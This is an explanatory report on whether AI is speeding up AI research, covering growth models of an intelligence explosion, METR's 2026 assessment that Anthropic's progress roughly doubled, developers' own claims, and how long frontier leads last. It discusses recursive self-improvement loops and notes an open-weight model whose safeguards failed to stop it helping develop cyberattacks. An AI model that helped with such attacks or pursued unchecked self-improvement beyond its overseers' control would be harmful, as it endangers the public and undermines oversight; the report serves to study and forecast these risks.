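The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power and laboratories respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output.

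The table below shows what happens to research effort if the supply of labour rises while computing power stays fixed. It uses the standard formula with a constant σ and gives the two inputs equal weight at the start:

| σ | With 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 5.3-fold | 11-fold | 16-fold |
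| 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 30-fold | 2,550-fold | No limit |

If the elasticity σ is 0.5, a million AI researchers would barely double research effort. If it is 0.8, they could increase it more than tenfold before the shortage of chips stopped further gains. In this model, an elasticity below 1 rules out endless acceleration but allows a large one-off increase in speed.

How high r must be for progress to accelerate also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the basic model. If σ is exactly 1 and computing power contributes half of research effort, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time, and then a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves.

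Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing power for as many years as possible between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. They looked at how research computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

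They got opposite answers from two measures of computing power. When they treated it as a simple quantity, σ was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace computing power. When they instead counted how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's best models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

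The answers conflict because the best models grew so quickly. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting computing power for researchers. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because frontier models used so much more computing power. Companies still didn't replace experiments with staff, which suggests they needed both.

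The data are too weak to show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption held the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They say that if the true ratio changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of about nine rather than one third, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research.

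The first estimate is uncertain too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. With the equal weights used in the table above, a value of 0.89 would limit the increase in research effort to roughly 300-fold.

In practice, the speedup depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts what will happen in the largest model, a fixed set of chips allows a thousand times as many experiments, and clever AI researchers could choose carefully which ones to run. Eth and Davidson also expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms make the frontier models better, so an experiment at the new frontier takes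 as much compute as before. The savings would help a developer that could learn what it needed from models less capable than its best one.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues looked at the period before full automation, when people and AI do the research together. A gain in software efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces further gains in efficiency. To measure the strength of this loop, they multiply its three steps:

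Strength of the loop = returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

If the result is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips. The estimate puts the returns to research at about 1, because both software efficiency and research effort had roughly tripled each year. The last term comes from comparing ECI scores with the computing power used in training, which showed that doubling effective compute raised a model's score by about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, or about 15% for each point.

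The researchers had almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to research effort, so they made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, so the loop was below the threshold.

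A figure of 9% gives a loop strength of about 0.56. By the reactor formula, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as with people alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true figure were twofold, the loop strength would be 0.28 and progress would be about 1.4 times as fast.

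However, an average can hide a recent rise. If each of the first eight points added 2% to research effort and each of the last eight added 15%, the total would still be about fourfold, and the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has probably been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it can't. Improving the first process can at most double overall efficiency, however good AI gets at it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also cite a model in which AI research is like picking apples, and AI can reach only those below a certain height. A new generation might quickly find all the improvements within its reach, and further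 progress would then depend on how much higher the next generation could reach.

Acceleration could also be limited to work that a computer can check, as Naam's doubts about AI judgement imply. There would then be rapid progress in coding and mathematics but little in most of the economy. AI that is strong only in these fields might still find a way to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings, and the gains would then spread to other work.

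Revenue creates another feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. This loop can produce acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. It should be slower than the software loop, because chips and data centres take time to build and local opposition can delay data centres. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after opposition from nearby residents.

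### More tasks or cheaper tasks

Tadepalli distinguishes two ways AI can help with research. It can do a larger share of the tasks, which he calls capability, or do more work per unit of computing power on tasks it already does, which he calls efficiency. He finds that a software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly, and that neither can make up for the other.

If only efficiency improves, a laboratory gets an enormous number of AI programmers that have to wait for people to do everything else. If only capability improves, AI can do almost every task, but the laboratory has to spread the same number of AI workers across all of them. The growth of research effort eventually depends on whichever of the two improves more slowly.

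He calculates a separate return for each, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. The efficiency return is r under another name. With growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where 0.92 a year means about 2.5-fold, it is:

Efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work lies beyond the horizon. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

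Since 2023, horizons have doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software. AI can raise total research output more when fewer tasks remain for people. The size of the increase depends on how easily some tasks can substitute for others, and he sets this elasticity of substitution at 0.61. The capability return comes to about 3.5.

If people still do 10% of the tasks, the simple version of Amdahl's law limits the gain in research output to tenfold. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold, so weak links constrain research much less.

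To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges that the evidence supports. The capability return was above 1 in 85% of them, the efficiency return in 56%, and both in 49%. He stresses that the data are too poor to treat 49% as the probability of an explosion.

The most useful thing to measure may be how quickly efficiency grows, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. At his central values, slowing efficiency growth by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

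Some of Tadepalli's assumptions are weak. METR chose its tasks to test AI, and they may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory, where a research project can last for months. If long tasks are much more common in that work than in METR's test, the capability return is lower. The return would still be about 1.4 at the bottom of his range for this input, so this assumption alone doesn't overturn his result.

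A bigger problem, as Tadepalli says, is that the model leaves out computing power for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, 49% is far too high. But the model could also understate the chance of an explosion, because AI that chose research directions much better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

Tadepalli's results don't really contradict those of Cunningham and colleagues, who found that the loop was too weak to sustain itself at the level of AI help laboratories had recently reported. Tadepalli asked what would happen as AI took over more of the work, if past trends continued. The loop could be too weak today and still become strong enough later.

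### Research taste

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replaced that scenario's takeoff forecast with a new model that gives a larger role to research taste, meaning the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn as much as possible from them. In this model, AI first automates coding, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits how much the extra programmers can achieve. Further acceleration therefore depends on AI with better research taste.

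AI with better research taste could get around the computing bottleneck by learning more from each experiment. If it learns twice as much, a laboratory can make twice as much progress on the same chips. Progress then keeps accelerating if taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But nobody has measured taste in systems better than the best human researchers, so forecasters have to extrapolate from differences between people.

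In the new model, coding is fully automated several years later than in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, partly because the model assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point. Superintelligence could follow within a year of automated coding in the model, or take much longer.

### How the models differ

| Model | How AI takes over research | Computing power for experiments | Main result |
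|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Gradually, along with work in the rest of the economy | Grows, with help from AI | Takeoff of about three years |
| Eth and Davidson | Completely | Fixed, but they expect ways around the shortage | r is probably above 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Completely | Fixed | About a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under one |
| Whitfill and Wu | Completely | Fixed, and either replaceable or essential | Explosion plausible only if labour can replace it |
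| AI Futures Project (2025) | Coding first, then research taste | Limits the number of experiments | Depends on how fast taste improves |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Partly, as at present | May weaken the loop | Loop below the threshold but getting stronger |
| Tadepalli | A growing share, but never all of it | Left out | Both conditions hold in 49% of draws |

The models most favourable to an explosion assume either that computing power for experiments won't matter much or that AI can work around a shortage of it. The token figures behind Naam's much lower estimate are consistent with such a shortage but don't prove one. A laboratory could test this directly by giving some teams more AI labour and others more chips, then comparing their progress.

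None of these models includes a second developer. A rival laboratory with similar chips and AI would also speed up, so it could have a system nearly as good as the leader's even if r is high.

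## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

One input to the growth models is how much today's AI adds to research. For most of 2026, outsiders had to guess this figure from what the companies chose to publish. METR based its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled on internal records, which Anthropic let it examine that autumn.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

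METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in as much time as about two and a half full-time employees and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, the computing power used in training, the amount of code each team produced, its spending on running AI agents, and its forecasts for a future model. In a few cases, it refused to provide information it considered too sensitive.

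METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a report of about 100 pages that METR gave to Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and the public version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. But researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

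ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but they apply most strongly to the evidence readers most want to see.

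METR's conclusion is more credible because its team hadn't expected it. The team had thought diminishing returns would prevent a marked acceleration unless some other input increased greatly. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate its progress. However, Anthropic's own public report in August had claimed less acceleration than METR found, which one would not expect from a company trying to impress investors.

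### The 1.9-fold estimate

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

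The 1.9 times estimate refers to how fast the models are improving, not how good they are. Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year and are now rising by 19. After a year at the new rate, Anthropic would have a model it would otherwise have reached about 11 months later.

Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that progress had otherwise continued at the same rate. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document describing that model's abilities and risks.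 METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models.

The estimate also depends on the method. Other reasonable methods gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR considered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers, which would make scores harder to compare between companies.

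Anthropic may also have been partly catching up, as it seems to have been when it built Mythos. If the best models from any developer had been improving by 13.5 points a year and Anthropic's by 10, and both rates then rose to 19, the speed-up would be 1.9-fold for Anthropic but only 1.4-fold for the field. A company can improve quickly for a while by adopting methods its rivals already use, without helping the field reach any given level sooner. But the 1.4 may be too low, since METR's access covered only Anthropic, and other developers probably had better models than those they had released.

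METR based its overall judgement on the interviews and the redacted evidence as well as the index. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

AECI consists mainly of well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at ordinary work. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed all the tests in a well-known coding benchmark, and they would have rejected roughly half. An AI could therefore raise its benchmark score a good deal and still leave its users with a lot of code to fix. But METR also warns that growth in AECI has sometimes understated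 growth in models' real-world capabilities.

The baseline may also be too low. METR says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to a normal pace.

METR followed the assessment on 20 November with evaluations of models that anyone can use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. METR had already had that difficulty with its time horizons.

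### What is causing the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's progress to speed up. METR could check this directly because it had figures for the compute Anthropic used in each area of training. Anthropic had been using more compute every year, which helped each generation improve on the last, but growth at the same rate as before cannot explain why progress became faster.

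This answers only part of the complaint that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing faster than its models' capabilities. A company can also spend more on running AI agents that write code and analyse results, and any speed-up that results would count as acceleration caused by AI. The speed-up would be real, but it would come from extra chips as well as better models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses that the number is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

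The table shows what an 80% share would mean for different estimates of the total speed-up. The last column uses the reactor formula to work out how strong the self-improvement loop would have to be, where 1 is the point at which it sustains itself:

| Total speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone | Implied strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.24-fold | 0.19 |
| 1.4-fold | 1.32-fold | 0.24 |
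| 1.9-fold | 1.72-fold | 0.42 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 0.62 |

At the bottom of METR's range, the loop would be about as weak as Naam estimated in September, and even at the top it would still need human researchers to keep it going. These figures are rough, partly because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the baseline period. Another reason is that the formula gives the speed-up after a gain has had its full effect through the loop, so if AI has improved very recently, some of its effect on research is still to come.

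Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. For instance, a researcher who used to spend two days writing the code for an experiment might now spend an hour describing it to Claude and checking the result, but the researcher still has to think of the experiment and decide what it means. METR saw some signs that AI working by itself would soon contribute more. But according to McCandlish's summary, it concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

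METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a serious one in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments, so acceleration could continue into later generations. This finding bears on the disagreement over whether a shortage of experiments will hold back AI researchers, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR is not confident in its conclusion, and its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

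### Why twelvefold productivity is not twelvefold progress

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this is double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR did so because people put little effort into answering the polls and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

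People can also mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of an earlier claim that staff were four times as productive. On this reading, AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as having each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour without AI, including meetings, writing and thinking. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely. By the same standard, a twelvefold gain would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having its team finish a year's work in a month without AI.

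A looser reading is that staff finish certain tasks much faster, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an engineer who needs one chart of some results used to spend a day making it, but now makes 12 charts in a day with AI. If the other 11 are only slightly useful, output has risen twelvefold but its value much less. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use at work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported change in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, and even those answers may be too high.

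Anthropic had earlier used an employee survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

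Even a real twelvefold increase in the work of every researcher would not make research 12 times faster if they had to share the same chips. The earlier formula for combining labour with computing power shows how much difference this could make. With equal weights on the two inputs and no extra chips, 12 times the labour gives:

| How easily labour replaces computing power (σ) | Increase in research effort |
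|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.9-fold |
| 1 | 3.5-fold |

Anthropic's overall progress would speed up by even less than its research effort, because part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up. A doubling of progress is therefore compatible with a very large gain for individual researchers, but it doesn't show that their guess of 12 was right.

Records of how much code staff produce don't rely on self-reports, but code output still has to be converted into an estimate of research output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed, and Kwa noted that Claude had checked the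 mathematics but no other person had.

In one simple economic model, researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding, and their output rises by:

Increase in research output = (increase in code)^(share of research that is coding)

An eightfold rise in code would then double research output if coding made up a third of the work. If coding made up a fifth, output would rise about 1.5-fold. Kwa also assumed that each new line of code is as useful as an old one. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and research output rises 1.6-fold, rather than doubling, if coding is a third of the work.

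### What Anthropic and OpenAI have claimed

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that its research was going significantly faster than it would without AI, but not twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

A private version of the same report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

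The figures may differ partly because they use different baselines. METR's doubling is relative to Anthropic's past rate of progress, while Anthropic's figure is relative to the rate it would have now without AI. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI would now be 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be speeding it up about 1.7-fold (2 ÷ 1.2). Both organisations could be right on these figures, but readers of the public report would still not have learned how close to two Anthropic's private estimate was.

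The difference matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later assessment and thought Anthropic had passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

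Anthropic had been more cautious in September. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling, and Zvi reports that it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That lower bound is consistent with METR's estimate of about two, and METR also had data from models that finished training later. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its policy.

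Also in September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which requires Claude to do more than assist, though people still supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes the index hard to verify.

The index suggests that Claude is taking on larger pieces of work, but it is weak evidence of how much research has sped up. If Claude did 26% of the research instantly and gave no help with the rest, research overall would go only about 1.35 times faster. Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead, so its total effect could be larger. But if people spend a lot of time supervising the work Claude leads, the gain from that part could be small.

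Benjamin Todd extrapolated the index and found that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was. Anthropic has probably given Claude the easiest projects first, so the later ones could take longer to hand over.

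OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous abilities, defines High as a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. A model also reaches Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

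A High rating therefore describes how much help researchers get, not how much faster OpenAI's models improve. The gap between the two levels is wide. If AI had doubled a company's pace of progress, the company would be well past the point where the assistant was useful but still far short of a fivefold speed-up.

Such an assistant may still need a lot of supervision, because as of July OpenAI's models were reliable only on very short research tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer and may do better, but a mid-career engineer can usually work for days before anyone needs to check the result. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

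### Evidence from outside the laboratories

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, tested AI on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers connected with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original papers' authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

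This fits METR's finding that AI contributes mainly as an assistant. The agents could write and run the code, which used to take researchers much of their time, but could not turn it into research experts would accept. Naam's doubt that AI has good judgement in work a computer can't check looks reasonable on this evidence. But there were only two projects, and Anthropic's staff had better models by October. People who have already answered a question may also be hard to satisfy with someone else's answer.

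The rejected papers don't show that AI fails to speed up research. If the original researchers had used the same agents as assistants, they could have chosen the experiments themselves and saved weeks of programming. They would have finished the papers sooner, although this would not have counted as a success for AI working alone.

Counts of discoveries could show whether this kind of help speeds up progress. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. A new proof or a working attack on software is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, because it solves a problem nobody had solved before.

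Such counts are still hard to interpret, as the spike in reported software flaws after Claude Mythos Preview showed. Public records are even less informative about AI research itself, because a laboratory that finds a better training algorithm can use it without ever telling anyone.

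## How long the leading developer stays ahead

A rival with similar chips and AI can stay close behind the leader even when research speeds up for every developer. On public rankings, rivals have usually caught up within weeks or months, but those rankings leave out models that developers use only internally.

### First place on the public index

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

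Leads have stayed short since then. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, GPT-6 Astra beat it about 12 weeks later, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed about 10 weeks after that.

These figures are for individual models, and a developer can keep the lead by replacing its top model with a better one. By Epoch AI's scores, first place passed from one model to another six times between August 2025 and June 2026, but only two of those changes put a different developer in the lead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 23 days later. OpenAI led for the rest of the ten months, although each model typically held first place for only weeks.

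The top scores are often too close to rank with confidence. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160 on one index, which put Anthropic in the lead for the first time since 2024. The two models were effectively tied, since GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 points in another edition of the index and Fable 5 leads by 0.8 in a third.

### The developers behind the first two

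Rank alone doesn't show how far behind a developer is. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for each developer's best public model in mid-2026 and converts the difference into months at the recent rate of 14 points a year:

| Developer | Best public model | ECI | Points behind | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1 week |
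| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 months |

The order in the middle is uncertain, because the likely range for each score is around ten points wide. Several of these developers have also released better models since. But the gap after second place is large. Christiano's argument depends on somebody having a slightly weaker version of the best system, which was the case in mid-2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both refused to serve a customer, though, the next-best model would have been about five months behind.

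### Open-weight models

Open-weight models matter more than their rank suggests because no developer can withdraw them. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months.

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated recalculations of the index. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

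Estimates of the lead also depend on the date from which it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, among the first open-weight models to beat GPT-5's score, came out in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5. But the first model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so Epoch AI's stricter method would put Kimi K2.6 only five months behind. The eight-month figure is closer to the usual meaning of lead time.

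Even for a single model, the measured lag depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that on the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, released nearly seven months earlier.

A few months could matter most in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well in tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, and gave a gap of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

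| Measure | Period or models | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter method |
| AISI's cyber tasks | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI's cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures show no clear trend, since the gap narrowed on AISI's tasks and widened slightly on the ECI. The gap was once wider, though, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the first strong open-weight one, DeepSeek-R1, followed only four months later, although it did not fully catch up.

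The true gap is probably larger than the published figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Some people who have compared the two kinds of benchmark think the gap is nearly twice as wide on the private ones.

AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but better than GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Open-weight developers that partly catch up can therefore make a somewhat weaker version of an ability available without the restrictions that American companies place on it.

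### Models that outsiders cannot use

Developers finish models well before they release them. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. During those four months, a ranking of publicly available models would have left out a system OpenAI had already demonstrated.

The best recent evidence is the training dates that The Indian Express reports for the three internal models in METR's assessment of Anthropic. All three were still unreleased when METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026:

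| Model | Finished training | Time unreleased by 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July | 3–4 months |
| Model 3 | August to September | 1–3 months |
| Model 4 | September to October | Up to 2 months |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later, and it may be one of the three. If it was Model 2, Anthropic had a finished version more than three months before customers did. If it was Model 4, the delay was about ten weeks at most. The end of training is only a rough guide to when staff could start using a model, because some may have used earlier versions and others may have had to wait for safety tests.

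METR also learned of an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released, so the practice of keeping models unreleased is older than the current race. Outsiders usually find out late. For example, METR assessed the risks of the models Anthropic had on 15 July and published its conclusions just over 16 weeks after that date.

At 14 points a year, a model three months ahead of the public frontier would score about 3.5 points higher. An open-weight developer four months behind the public frontier would then be seven months behind what the leader's own researchers use. The practical difference may be greater. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, so they can do more even with the same model. His figure is a rough guess, but a company that can run thousands of copies for days has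 an advantage over someone with a monthly subscription.

Internal models do not necessarily widen the leader's advantage over its closest rival. If two companies' public models are equally good and each has an internal model three months ahead of its public one, the companies are still level. If one company's internal model is three months ahead and the other's is only one month ahead, the first company leads by two months, even though their public scores are tied. Outsiders cannot tell which case describes OpenAI and Anthropic, because METR's dates cover only Anthropic.

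### How progress reaches rivals

Progress spreads to other developers through publication, copying of outputs, staff moves, purchase and theft.

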